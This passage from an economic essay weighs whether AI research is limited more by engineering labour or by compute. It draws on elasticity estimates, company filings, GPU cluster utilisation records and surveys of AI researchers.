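Whitfill and Wu see an argument for each version. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate. The second argument is much weaker because of how they measured research compute.

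### The fixed ratio and other weak data

Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research compute. Because OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, they set research compute at a third of estimated training compute for every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, because K is based on it. It cancels, so the equation relates relative prices only to headcount. The estimate of −0.10 then means that companies with a given amount of training compute did not employ fewer people when people were expensive relative to chips, which is weak evidence about experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute has changed much.

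The ratio is doubtful even for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI worked from reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch assumed a two-year spread and so put actual spending on research compute at $2 billion, which makes the ratio two to three. The reports rest on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter.

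A larger problem is that "training" is ambiguous. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs for OpenAI's released models cost only about $500 million of the $5 billion the company spent on research and training. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute as one-third of the compute used to train released models, which would put OpenAI's research spending at about $170 million. The true figure could be more than 20 times as large, depending on how much of the $4.5 billion counts as research.

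An error of the same proportion every year would not affect the estimated elasticity, because the regression's constant would absorb it, but an error that drifted over time would bias the estimate. If the ratio of research compute to final training compute rose as chips became cheaper, the true elasticity in the raw-compute version is higher than 2.58, and if the ratio fell, it is lower.

Later evidence suggests that the ratio varies between companies. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the listing documents of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. They estimated that final runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's spending on research and development compute and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's, against 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's. For each dollar spent on final runs, MiniMax thus spent about three dollars on other development work, Z.ai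 seven and OpenAI nine. The error bars are wide, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent if a single family of models is excluded. Experiments also tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the ratios would be lower in computations than in dollars. The figures cover only one period for each company, so they don't show how the ratio has changed over time.

The other inputs have problems too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. Good pay data exist only for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and the remaining figures come from job adverts, salary websites and visa records. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that salary was always 40 per cent of total pay. They repeated the analysis with different data and methods:

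| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They call the results qualitatively similar throughout, but calculating compute prices differently changes the raw-compute estimate from strong substitutes to slight complements. The second estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so Cobb-Douglas, with its elasticity of 1, remains possible.

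Counting effective compute, as Davidson proposed, would also bring the raw-compute estimate closer to 1. Better algorithms make each experiment cheaper, so the price of effective compute has fallen further than chip prices have, and companies' purchases responded less strongly to that fall than the raw estimate implies. If algorithmic efficiency had grown as fast as the ratio of wages to chip prices, an estimate of 2.58 would correspond to a true elasticity of about 1.8. This correction doesn't change the near-frontier version, because better algorithms increase effective research compute and effective training compute by the same proportion.

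The regression can't establish whether the elasticity is above or below 1, so it does little to narrow the disagreement between Epoch and Davidson. But it shows how much of that disagreement depends on the value of experiments far below the frontier.

### Labour's share in newer accounts

OpenAI's labour share of 0.41 depends on how compute and pay are counted. If research compute is $2 billion, the same salaries make up 0.26 of the total. Counting all development compute except final runs lowers the share to 0.13. If the $700 million excludes stock and salary is 40 per cent of total pay, staff cost $1.75 billion, and labour's share in the original comparison rises to 0.64.

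Company filings give somewhat better figures. The table uses Epoch AI's reading of the two Chinese companies' listing documents. For Anthropic, it combines Tom's Hardware's estimate of compute for training, research and internal use with the staff costs in TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026).

| Company and period | Staff | Research and development compute | Labour's share |
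|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $48 million | $142 million | 0.25 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $72 million | $183 million | 0.28 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $3.1 billion | at least $5.9 billion | at most 0.34 |

The compute column includes final training runs, and leaving them out would raise labour's share to about 0.3 at both Chinese companies. The staff column includes people who do no research, and leaving them out would lower labour's share. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI's estimates give a share of 0.41, but only if all $2.9 billion of its non-compute costs are counted as staff costs. Figures from the company's prospectus have since superseded that estimate. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gives operating expenses of $12.65 billion for the year, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, which leaves $5.3 billion for other costs.

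Stock makes an even larger difference to labour's share. It made up $2.2 billion of Anthropic's $3.1 billion in staff costs for the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Without stock, labour's share would be 0.13. Anthropic has also promised employees shares that it won't record as an expense until it goes public. If it had gone public on 30 June, it would have recorded another $2.9 billion for work already done, some of it perhaps before 2026. Including all of that would raise labour's share to 0.50. Stock is a real cost of hiring, so the figures that include it are more informative than 0.13.

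Anthropic's recorded labour share is about a third, which is close to the share in Ho and Whitfill's example and well below the 55 per cent that Greenblatt's rule of thumb implies. However, a company that can't hire all the people it wants would also have a lower labour share, and Anthropic's shortage of chips raises its share.

The benefit of a large increase in labour depends on both labour's share and the elasticity. If labour's share is 0.34 and compute stays fixed, ten times as much labour would multiply research output by 3.2 with an elasticity of 2.58, by 2.2 under Cobb-Douglas, and by 2.0 with an elasticity of 0.89. It would add nothing if the elasticity were zero. Apart from that extreme, uncertainty about labour's share matters about as much as uncertainty about the elasticity. Under Cobb-Douglas, the same increase in labour would raise output by only 35 per cent at a company with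 a labour share of 0.13, but would more than triple it at one with a share of 0.50.

OpenAI has filed for a listing only confidentially and doesn't plan to list this year, so there is no prospectus to compare with Anthropic's.

### Compute per employee

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, roughly 170 per cent more than a year earlier. Its spending on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 rose by 329 per cent from the same months of 2025. Compute spending per employee therefore rose by about 60 per cent, though part of that increase went on serving customers.

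Spending on training, research and internal use in the first half was $5.93 billion, or $1.1 million per employee for the six months, based on the September headcount. The actual figure was higher because the headcount was lower in the first half. At two dollars per GPU-hour, $1.1 million would rent about 21,500 GPU-hours a week for each employee. The experiment in the worked example takes 20 hours of labour and 500 GPU-hours, so an engineer could complete two a week and would use only 1,000 GPU-hours.

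This allows a rough check on Ruthenis's claim that leading companies have no spare processors for ten times as many small experiments. If a fifth of Anthropic's staff did nothing but run experiments of this size, they would use about 1 per cent of that $5.93 billion of compute, and ten times as many experiments would use about 9 per cent. The company's total compute is clearly large enough for that, although it would have to take the chips from other uses and a researcher might still struggle to get them. However, a handful of near-frontier experiments could use all of the company's compute.

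A company can spend most of its research budget on compute even though labour is most of the cost of its small experiments. TechRadar puts Anthropic's staff costs at $322,000 per employee for the third quarter, or about $620 per hour of a 40-hour week. At that rate, the 20 engineer-hours in the worked example would cost $12,400, against $1,000 for compute. Even if an engineer who launches and debugs experiments costs only a quarter of the average, labour would cost three times as much as compute. At the average rate, compute would cost more than the 20 hours of labour only if the experiment used more than about 6,200 GPU-hours.

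### Whether companies would simply hire more engineers

If AI companies were short of competent engineers, Ruthenis would expect them to hire more, and they have the money to do so. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to CNN Chile. It is hiring quickly, at an average cost of about $1.3 million a year per employee. No company would pay that much if more labour added nothing to its output, though the average includes senior researchers and staff outside research.

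His argument supports only the conclusion that, if companies can hire freely, one more engineer at today's pay is worth roughly what that engineer costs. We can infer little from this about the value of Greenblatt's nearly free engineers. Similarly, a company that stops buying chips at two dollars per GPU-hour might buy many more at twenty cents.

However, companies may not be able to hire freely. Few engineers have experience with large training runs, and a company that offers more to new hires may have to raise pay for its existing staff too. If employing 1 per cent more people means paying everyone 0.5 per cent more, each new hire costs the company one and a half times that person's pay. The company will then stop hiring even though another engineer would still be worth considerably more than the going wage. Anthropic's staff costs in the third quarter were 3.5 times those of a year earlier,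 while its headcount was 2.7 times as large, so the average cost of an employee rose by about 30 per cent. That is consistent with a shortage of talent, but it could also reflect a different mix of staff or the rising value of the company's stock. Ruthenis pointed to capable juniors outside the companies, who can help with small experiments but can't immediately replace people who know a company's own systems.

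Coordination also limits how much a company gains from hiring. New engineers need help from the people whose workload they were hired to reduce, and larger teams spend more time dividing tasks and agreeing on changes to shared code. Doubling the staff might therefore help little, even if engineering work delayed most of the company's experiments. A tool that saves time for the existing engineers would avoid much of this extra work, although a large group of AI agents working in parallel would need coordinating too.

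The compute that each new researcher uses lends some support to Ruthenis's argument. If Anthropic gave new employees as much research, training and internal compute per person as its existing staff have, each would need at least $2.2 million of compute a year on top of their pay. A company short of chips might turn down a good engineer for that reason. This applies mainly to people who will run large experiments, not to engineers who make existing workloads use less compute.

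Greenblatt's point about speed is harder to test with spending data, because companies can't hire people who work ten times as fast. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as identical, so their estimates concern the number of workers and not their speed. Suppose five experiments, each building on the last, each need 2.5 days of engineering followed by 2.5 days of processor time. One engineer would finish in 25 days, and adding nine more would help little. An engineer who worked ten times as fast would finish in about 14 days. Even greater speed would save at most about one more day, because the runs alone take 12.5 days.

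## Records of how busy research GPUs are

Ruthenis expected companies' chips to be busy around the clock already. Company accounts show roughly how much compute a company has, but not how busy its chips are. Several companies and universities have published logs from their own clusters, which allow a partial test of Ruthenis's claim. The answer depends heavily on what "busy" means, because a cluster can have a long queue and still do little computing.

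### Four measures of use

Occupancy, the share of GPUs assigned to jobs, comes from the scheduler's log. A GPU counts as occupied even if its job does nothing.

Counters on the chip measure processor utilisation. The most common counter gives the share of time in which any program is running on the GPU. The A100, an Nvidia chip that many of these clusters use, has 108 processing units, and a job that keeps just one of them busy can register 100 per cent. A finer counter averages over all the units and would give the same job less than 1 per cent.

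The share of theoretical arithmetic speed compares the calculations a model needs each second with the most its chips could perform. This share is lower still, because a busy unit may be waiting for data from memory. It is commonly reported for single training runs but rarely in cluster records. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, left it out of their study of Meta's clusters because it is hard to apply to a cluster running varied jobs.

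Queueing time is the delay between submitting a job and its start. It is the measure that researchers notice most.

These measures differed on a Princeton University cluster of 319 A100s, where Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, recorded activity ten times a second. The median wait was nearly two hours for a job that needed one GPU and two days for a job that needed several. With queues that long, most of the GPUs were probably assigned to jobs, yet on average only 29 per cent of the cluster's processing capacity was active. The share of theoretical arithmetic speed achieved must have been lower still, since inactive units do no calculations.

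Chemists and chemical engineers reserved about 60 per cent of the GPU time at Princeton, and computer scientists only 5 per cent, so the cluster isn't typical of machine learning. But it does show that a long queue is poor evidence that the processors are busy.

### Full clusters and long queues

Meta's records give Ruthenis the most support. They cover 4 million jobs on two research clusters with about 24,000 A100s in total. Average use, which appears to mean occupancy, was 83 per cent on one cluster and 85 per cent on the other. Kokolis and colleagues describe the clusters as fully loaded and say that any downtime causes excessive queueing. Some of the remaining 15 to 17 per cent is hard to use because machines fail and free GPUs are often scattered across too many machines for a large job.

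Hu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters*, found that four clusters at the Chinese company SenseTime also had most of their GPUs assigned to jobs, with average occupancy between 65 and 90 per cent and only a small drop at night. But jobs queued while other GPUs stood idle, because SenseTime divided each cluster into fixed portions for separate groups, and a busy group couldn't borrow from a quiet one. A researcher can therefore be short of compute in a company that has some to spare, so the trouble OpenAI's Superalignment team had getting its share doesn't show whether OpenAI's chips were all busy.

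Small jobs should be the easiest to fit in because they can use scattered GPUs, and at Microsoft they did wait less. Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*, report that in one large group 10 per cent of single-GPU jobs waited at least ten minutes, compared with 25 per cent of jobs that needed more than four GPUs. For jobs on two or more GPUs, a shortage of free GPUs close together caused about 80 per cent of the waiting time.

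*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found the opposite at Shanghai AI Laboratory, where the jobs that waited longest were short evaluations of partly trained large language models. Most of these evaluations needed fewer than four GPUs. The laboratory reserved most of its GPUs for pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, and ran evaluations at low priority on the rest. Meta also gives large jobs priority, and its scheduler can interrupt a small job once it has run for two hours. In one case, a 1,024-GPU job crashed and restarted 35 times, interrupting other jobs 548 times.

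Some of this waiting comes from the order in which jobs run. Hu and colleagues simulated running a month of SenseTime's jobs in order of arrival and found average waits of 2.3 to 14.7 hours, depending on the cluster. They then simulated predicting how much GPU time each job would need and running the smallest first. Average waits fell to between 11 minutes and 1.8 hours on the same GPUs, and jobs longer than six hours also waited less. The simulation omitted the common practice of letting small jobs fill gaps in the schedule, so a real cluster might gain less. Reordering the queue gives researchers their results sooner without adding computing capacity.

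Queue lengths can also be a poor measure of how much compute people want. Researchers who expect a two-day wait may not submit the job, or may cut it down to one GPU, as Sheinberg and colleagues suspect some did at Princeton. But people will ask for more GPU time when it doesn't come out of their own budget. An experiment that nobody had time to set up never reaches the scheduler, so a shortage of engineering labour would appear in these logs only as unassigned GPUs. A few large jobs that are easy to launch could occupy those GPUs and hide the shortage.

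### What the assigned GPUs are doing

The newest record is *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), which covers jobs of at least two hours on a university AI cluster in February and March 2026. For 24 per cent of the GPU time assigned to these jobs, no program was loaded on the GPU, for instance because the job was still downloading a model. For another 15 per cent, a program was loaded but the GPU was doing almost nothing. The remaining 61 per cent counted as active, but the threshold for activity was only about 5 per cent of capacity.

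The table shows this alongside the main figures from the older records. The Alibaba figure comes from the Shanghai study, which compares its own clusters with the records Weng and colleagues published in 2022.

| Operator | GPUs | Period | Measure of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 2,500 | October to December 2017 | 52% mean utilisation of assigned GPUs (common counter) |
| SenseTime | 6,416 | April to September 2020 | 65–90% occupancy |
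| Alibaba | 6,742 | two months of 2020 | 4% median utilisation (common counter) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 4,704 | March to August 2023 | 97–99% median utilisation (common counter); about 40% (finer counter) |
| Meta | about 24,000 | 11 months of 2023 and 2024 | 83% and 85% occupancy |
| Princeton | 319 | ten days in autumn 2024 | 29% mean utilisation (finer counter) |
| University AI cluster | 756 | February to March 2026 | 61% of assigned time active |

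The rows don't form a trend, because the measures and the workloads differ. Alibaba's cluster, for example, also served finished models to users, and GPUs used for that often sit waiting for requests. The Shanghai row is the most relevant to today's AI companies. The common counter showed its GPUs as nearly always either fully busy or doing nothing, and the median GPU as fully busy. The finer counter gave a median of only about 40 per cent. About 30 per cent of the GPUs were idle, judging by how little power they drew.

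Small jobs take up little of this time. At Meta, jobs that used less than one eight-GPU server made up over 90 per cent of all jobs but under 10 per cent of GPU time. Single-GPU jobs used 3 to 12 per cent of GPU time at SenseTime and less than 2 per cent in Shanghai. Alibaba is again the exception, with single-GPU jobs using more than 68 per cent.

These shares give another rough check on whether a company has room for ten times as many small experiments. If small jobs took a full 10 per cent of Meta's used GPU time, they occupied about 8 per cent of its GPUs. Even if every unassigned GPU had been usable, Meta would have had room for only about three times as many small jobs, so running ten times as many would have meant taking GPUs from large jobs. On the newer of the two Shanghai clusters, evaluations made up 93 per cent of jobs but used 0.8 per cent of GPU time, so ten times as many would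 have needed only 8 per cent of GPU time. Ruthenis is therefore roughly right that a busy company lacks idle processors for a tenfold increase, but the increase might take little GPU time from its large runs. Many of these small jobs were tests of code or evaluations of models, so the number of jobs isn't the number of experiments.

A large share of GPU time goes to jobs that don't finish. At Microsoft, jobs that users stopped took 38 per cent of GPU time, and jobs that failed even after automatic retries took 18 per cent. In Shanghai, cancelled jobs took over 60 per cent and failed ones about 10 per cent, which left 20 to 30 per cent for jobs that ran to completion. Failed jobs took 9 per cent at SenseTime. At Meta, hardware faults affected only 0.2 per cent of jobs, but these were mostly large and accounted for 19 per cent of GPU time. Most of that work wasn't lost, because a job can restart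 from its last saved copy.

GPU time spent on cancelled runs can still be useful, because a researcher who stops a run when the idea clearly isn't working has learned what she wanted to know and saved the compute needed to finish it. Many researchers could probably stop sooner. Among the Microsoft jobs whose logs included the necessary data, successful jobs spent an average of 62 per cent of their GPU time on the last 0.1 per cent of improvement. That would be a poor use of compute when the aim is a working model, but an experiment that compares two nearly equal methods may depend on a difference of 0.1 per cent.

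Some idle time is also deliberate. At Princeton, jobs that never used their GPU took 2.8 per cent of reserved GPU time, mostly in reservations of more than eight hours. Some of these jobs may have been mistakes, but others may have come from people holding a GPU they expected to need. Keeping an idle GPU is sensible for someone who would otherwise have to rejoin the queue, but it makes the queue longer for everyone else.

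None of these records measures how useful the runs were. A fully used GPU may be repeating a comparison that somebody has already made, and a two-minute evaluation may prevent a month of misdirected training.

### How engineering frees compute

When jobs are queuing for GPUs that are poorly used, engineers can fit in more experiments by making the jobs more efficient. Suppose the group from the worked example, which has 64 GPUs, runs experiments that each need 2,000 GPU-hours at 30 per cent utilisation. The GPUs can run 5.4 of these a week. If engineers raise utilisation to 45 per cent, and the extra activity is all useful work, each experiment needs only 1,333 GPU-hours, so the same GPUs can run 8.1 a week, or 50 per cent more.

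This has the same effect as adding 32 GPUs, which would cost about $10,750 a week at two dollars per GPU-hour. Compute is the limit here, and the experiments take up only 108 of the engineers' 400 weekly hours. If the repair takes 300 hours, the engineers can do nearly all of it in one week of spare time. Labour and compute are therefore not independent constraints, because more engineering labour can raise throughput even when every GPU is assigned and the queue is long.

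For experiments that need 500 GPU-hours at 30 per cent utilisation, the same repair would not at first increase the number run. The GPUs could run 32 experiments a week instead of 21.5, but the engineers could still set up only 20, and fewer while they worked on the repair. Higher utilisation raises the experiment size at which compute becomes the limit from about 538 GPU-hours to about 806, measured at the old utilisation.

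Higher utilisation does not always mean more useful work. When Sheinberg and colleagues ran a program that did nothing but loop, their counters recorded it as activity. In real training, however, utilisation and useful work can rise closely together. Jeon and colleagues trained an image-recognition model on two GPUs, first in one server and then split across two servers that shared a network with other jobs. Using one server instead of two raised utilisation from 36.5 to 57.7 per cent and the number of images processed each second from 74 to 115, about 55 per cent more training from the same number of chips. On a crowded cluster, though, other jobs would have to wait longer for a suitable place.

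Shanghai AI Laboratory sped up the training and evaluation of language models by rewriting its software. A new way of dividing a 123-billion-parameter model among 2,048 GPUs made training about 16 per cent faster, equivalent to adding about 330 GPUs if speed rises in proportion to their number. It also found that one evaluation of a model's programming ability left the GPU idle for almost half its running time, first while loading the model and preparing data, and later while CPUs tested the programs the model had written. Separating these steps from the GPU work made a batch of evaluations run up to 1.8 times as fast.

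Engineers can't recover all the idle capacity. Lei and colleagues found that 48 per cent of the idle spells in running programs followed heavy data transfer between the GPU and its host machine, and 17 per cent followed heavy network traffic. This suggests that programs were often waiting for data, as with the badly written data loader, but the telemetry isn't enough to establish the cause. Another remedy is to run two jobs on one GPU. That would suit Princeton, where three quarters of single-GPU jobs used less than a fifth of both the memory and the processing units, better than Shanghai, where half the GPUs on one cluster had more than three quarters of their memory full.

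We don't know how much room for improvement remains at today's leading laboratories. The most recent industrial records end in 2024, and companies that spend billions of dollars on chips have had strong reason to make the obvious repairs since then, especially where many jobs share the same code. At labour costs of $155 to $620 an hour, estimated from Anthropic's accounts, the 300-hour repair would pay for itself in 4 to 17 weeks on 64 GPUs, or in 7 to 29 hours on 6,400 GPUs that all benefited equally.

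Optimising code saves less money on a single small experiment than on a large run. For an experiment that uses 500 GPU-hours, raising utilisation from 30 to 45 per cent would save 167 GPU-hours, or $333. That would pay for about two hours of engineering at the lower rate or half an hour at the higher one, so a careful engineer would usually leave the code alone. AI systems that can optimise training code for a few dollars would make these improvements worthwhile.

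## What researchers report in surveys and interviews

Surveys and interviews can reveal a shortage of engineering labour that cluster logs don't show, because researchers may remember experiments they never had time to set up.

Some studies ask researchers what takes up their time, and others ask what would speed up their work. The answers can suggest different limits. In the worked example, every hour that the engineers spend on a 2,000-GPU-hour experiment goes to engineering, yet compute limits the group's output. How people spend their time is therefore weak evidence about what limits them.

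### Where the time goes

Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), based on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, gives the most detailed account of researchers' working days. Six stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that this takes little dedicated time. All eight said that engineering and debugging could take a lot of time. One put debugging at about 70 per cent of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails to work, compared with slightly less than half in the worked example.

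These are impressions, because Owen didn't measure anyone's hours, and planning overlaps with reading and designing experiments. His two accounts also differ slightly on senior staff. The shorter one, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), describes engineering as a core part of everyone's work even as they gain seniority. The full report adds that the more senior participants spent less time on it as they moved into managing others.

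Participants who worked on small experiments barely mentioned launching and monitoring runs, while those directly involved with large ones described this as a serious challenge. One kept a big spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each was due to run. Much of this engineering labour goes on rationing scarce processors, so a shortage of compute can show up as extra work for people.

Owen also asked how much time an AI agent would save if it could implement and run a well-defined experiment by itself. One participant said 60 per cent of his working time, and another said hours or days in a project of several months. By Amdahl's law, removing 60 per cent of someone's work makes them at most 2.5 times as productive. The number of experiments would rise that much only if there were enough processors to run them.

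The interview script didn't ask whether compute limited anyone's experiments, but three participants raised it as an obstacle to automation. They thought that agents might need a lot of compute and that companies might prefer to use it for experiments and larger models, which is close to Ruthenis's objection. One participant thought that writing new code by hand was part of good research, because it made him notice the decisions he would have to revisit when something went wrong. If he is right, some engineering is also research, and handing it to an agent would save less time than it seems.

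Owen found his participants through publications, professional contacts and referrals. Only three of the eight worked, or had recently worked, at large industrial laboratories, and two were graduate students. A sample this small can show what kinds of work exist, but not how a typical laboratory divides its time.

Later work hasn't filled this gap. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found little data on what AI research and development consists of. Their paper, *When AI Builds AI*, describes a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with participants from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Part of the paper's breakdown of AI research and development comes from a small qualitative study whose six categories match Owen's, so the paper doesn't independently confirm his account.

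They distinguish scientists' tasks, such as forming hypotheses, interpreting surprises and allocating compute, from engineers' tasks, such as writing code, fixing bugs and watching runs, and report that AI appears to help most with the engineering. One successful researcher at the workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, AI models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading company was using internal tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. Both anecdotes concern labour saved on particular tasks, so they don't show whether anyone's experiments finished sooner.

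### What 900 times the labour would do

In March 2024, Forethought asked the five researchers it interviewed what would happen if labour were almost unlimited. In the scenario, each employee of an AI company gained 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast, which multiplied the company's cognitive labour by 900. Compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the copies ran on extra compute that was free to the company.

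The researchers first reconsidered a past project that had lasted at least a month, then estimated how quickly the whole field would advance. The table gives their answers as multiples of normal speed. The figures for bugs and smaller experiments refer to the experimental part of a project, while the figures for allocation refer to the whole project.

| Researcher | Past project | Overall progress | No bugs | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of people and compute |
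|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 | more than fixing bugs | about the same as fixing bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps far more | 20 | 2 to 5 | 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 | "massively" faster | little effect |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 to 10 | 1.05 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 |

Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint in this scenario. That doesn't mean compute is the main constraint today, because almost any research group given 900 times the labour would run short of compute, even one that is now short of engineers.

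If progress depends on labour raised to a fixed power, an estimate of a 20-fold speed-up from 900 times the labour implies an exponent of 0.44, and an estimate of a twofold speed-up implies 0.10. Greenblatt's rule of thumb has an exponent of 0.55, which would give a 42-fold speed-up, more than any of the five researchers expected. But if headcount counts only to the power 0.3, as Greenblatt assumed for AutomatedCorp, the 900-fold increase is equivalent to about an 83-fold increase, and his rule gives a speed-up of about 11. Both comparisons are weak evidence, since the researchers stressed how unsure they were.

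The same researchers said that small experiments are usually limited by coding time, both for the experiment itself and for any new feature it needs. If coding were much faster, a company could test many more ideas at small scale. Large experiments lose little time to bugs because teams usually find the bugs at small scale first. One researcher added that fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model a little more for a particular purpose, depends more on talent than on compute. Another said that a backlog of jobs was already waiting for processors. A company can therefore have too few engineers for its small experiments while also lacking compute for its other work.

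The five researchers disagreed most about how far labour could reduce the need for compute. One estimated that running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible would speed up experimental work by 5 per cent, while another estimated a tenfold speed-up. One thought GPU use was already close to optimal, especially for large experiments, while another thought companies wasted a great deal through poor communication and work of doubtful value. Forethought found all five through its professional networks and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

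While preparing *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid AI progress, the AI Futures Project asked researchers by what factor AI assistance was already multiplying their company's algorithmic progress. It initially reported that four researchers at leading companies had put the figure at about 1.1 to 1.2 in late 2024. The fuller list has five answers, given between November 2024 and March 2025: just under 1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2. The lowest came from someone who had left the field's leading companies.

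The question was about research speed-up, but at least two respondents seem to have confused it with researcher uplift. The difference matters even when the gains are small. If AI made everyone at a company 1.2 times as productive, Greenblatt's rule would put the speed-up in algorithmic progress at only about 1.1. The forecasters used 1.05 for December 2024, partly because they compared it with a later starting point and partly because they thought respondents had allowed too little for the other inputs to research. With five answers and a correction of that size, the poll mostly rules out insiders having seen a large speed-up at the time.

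### What researchers would buy with more money

In mid-2022, CSET came close to asking AI researchers in the United States which input most limited their work. It asked what they would spend the extra money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that 52 per cent would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

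This is evidence for labour over compute, but not necessarily for engineering labour, because the 52 per cent combines respondents who would hire researchers with those who would hire programmers or engineers. In another question, 90 per cent of respondents rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important to their most significant project, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of compute. The skills category also covers both research taste and coding. Both results are consistent with Ruthenis's view that senior researchers' judgement is scarce and routine engineering isn't.

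CSET also asked how often shortages had changed respondents' plans over the previous two years. Respondents had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of researchers than for lack of compute. How often they had revised projects didn't differ significantly between the two shortages, and 76 per cent had revised one at least sometimes because they lacked compute. One possible reason is that a researcher can shrink an experiment to fit the GPUs available, but can't shrink the work of setting it up nearly as much. These smaller experiments still get run, so a shortage of compute may reduce the size of experiments more than their number.

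The order changed when CSET asked what the government could usefully provide. Grants were the most popular choice, picked by 325 respondents, while 268 chose compute and only 148 chose technical staff. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people value flexible resources and may distrust staff they haven't vetted themselves. A GPU is also useful sooner, because it can run any job on the first day while a new engineer is still learning the project. The question about a doubled budget let respondents pick their own staff, so it is the better guide to the value of labour.

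Researchers also choose projects to suit the compute they have. One respondent wrote that he picked work that a lack of compute wouldn't block, and that there were several lifetimes' worth of it. People like him report no shortage, though they might do different research with more processors. The people who replied may also differ from those who didn't. CSET received 533 full or partial responses from a list of about 31,000 addresses, a response rate of less than 2 per cent.

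The same respondents gave compute more credit when they thought about the field as a whole. Fifty-nine per cent strongly agreed that more compute had driven the past decade's progress, while 32 per cent said the same of more researchers. For the next decade, the figure for compute fell to 40 per cent, and better algorithms came first with 53 per cent. Researchers can consistently credit compute for the field's progress and want to hire for their own projects, because a few enormous training runs produce many of the field's best-known results and most researchers never work on one.

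*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading venues, though most questions went to only some of them. One question asked how much slower progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of a given input. Respondents thought progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and least with half the researcher effort or half the algorithmic progress. They considered all the inputs important, and their answers varied widely.

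Some respondents may have misunderstood the question, because half of a fall in price is a less clear idea than half the researcher effort. If the price of a computation fell from $1 to 10 cents, half of that fall could mean a price of 55 cents or, in proportional terms, about 32 cents. Grace and colleagues also suspected misunderstandings, because unusually many people answered that progress wouldn't have changed at all or would have stopped completely. The result also concerns AI progress in general, which includes the benefits of larger final training runs, so it is weak evidence about the number of experiments.

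### Universities and companies

CSET found that academics and company researchers differed much less than one might expect in their complaints about compute and staff. Academics had spent less money on compute for their most compute-intensive project, but they reported using about as many GPU-hours as people in industry. Similar GPU-hours can still mean unequal amounts of computing, because an old chip does much less work in an hour than a new one. Academics were more likely to say that their compute needs had grown faster than their access, but they weren't significantly more worried about the next decade.

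CSET's industry respondents included machine learning engineers at all kinds of firms, not just the leading AI companies, and they answered before ChatGPT came out and spending on large models soared. Their answers depended more on how much compute they used than on where they worked. Heavy users worried more about future access and, according to CSET's summary, more often made compute their first budget priority. That fits the views of Forethought's interviewees, whose companies train some of the largest models. Heavy use doesn't by itself cause the shortage, since people who want to run large experiments will seek out places that have many GPUs.

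*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics, mostly PhD students, at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time for one experiment, and the better equipped could use four for weeks or eight to 16 for days. Eighty-five per cent of respondents had no budget for renting cloud compute.

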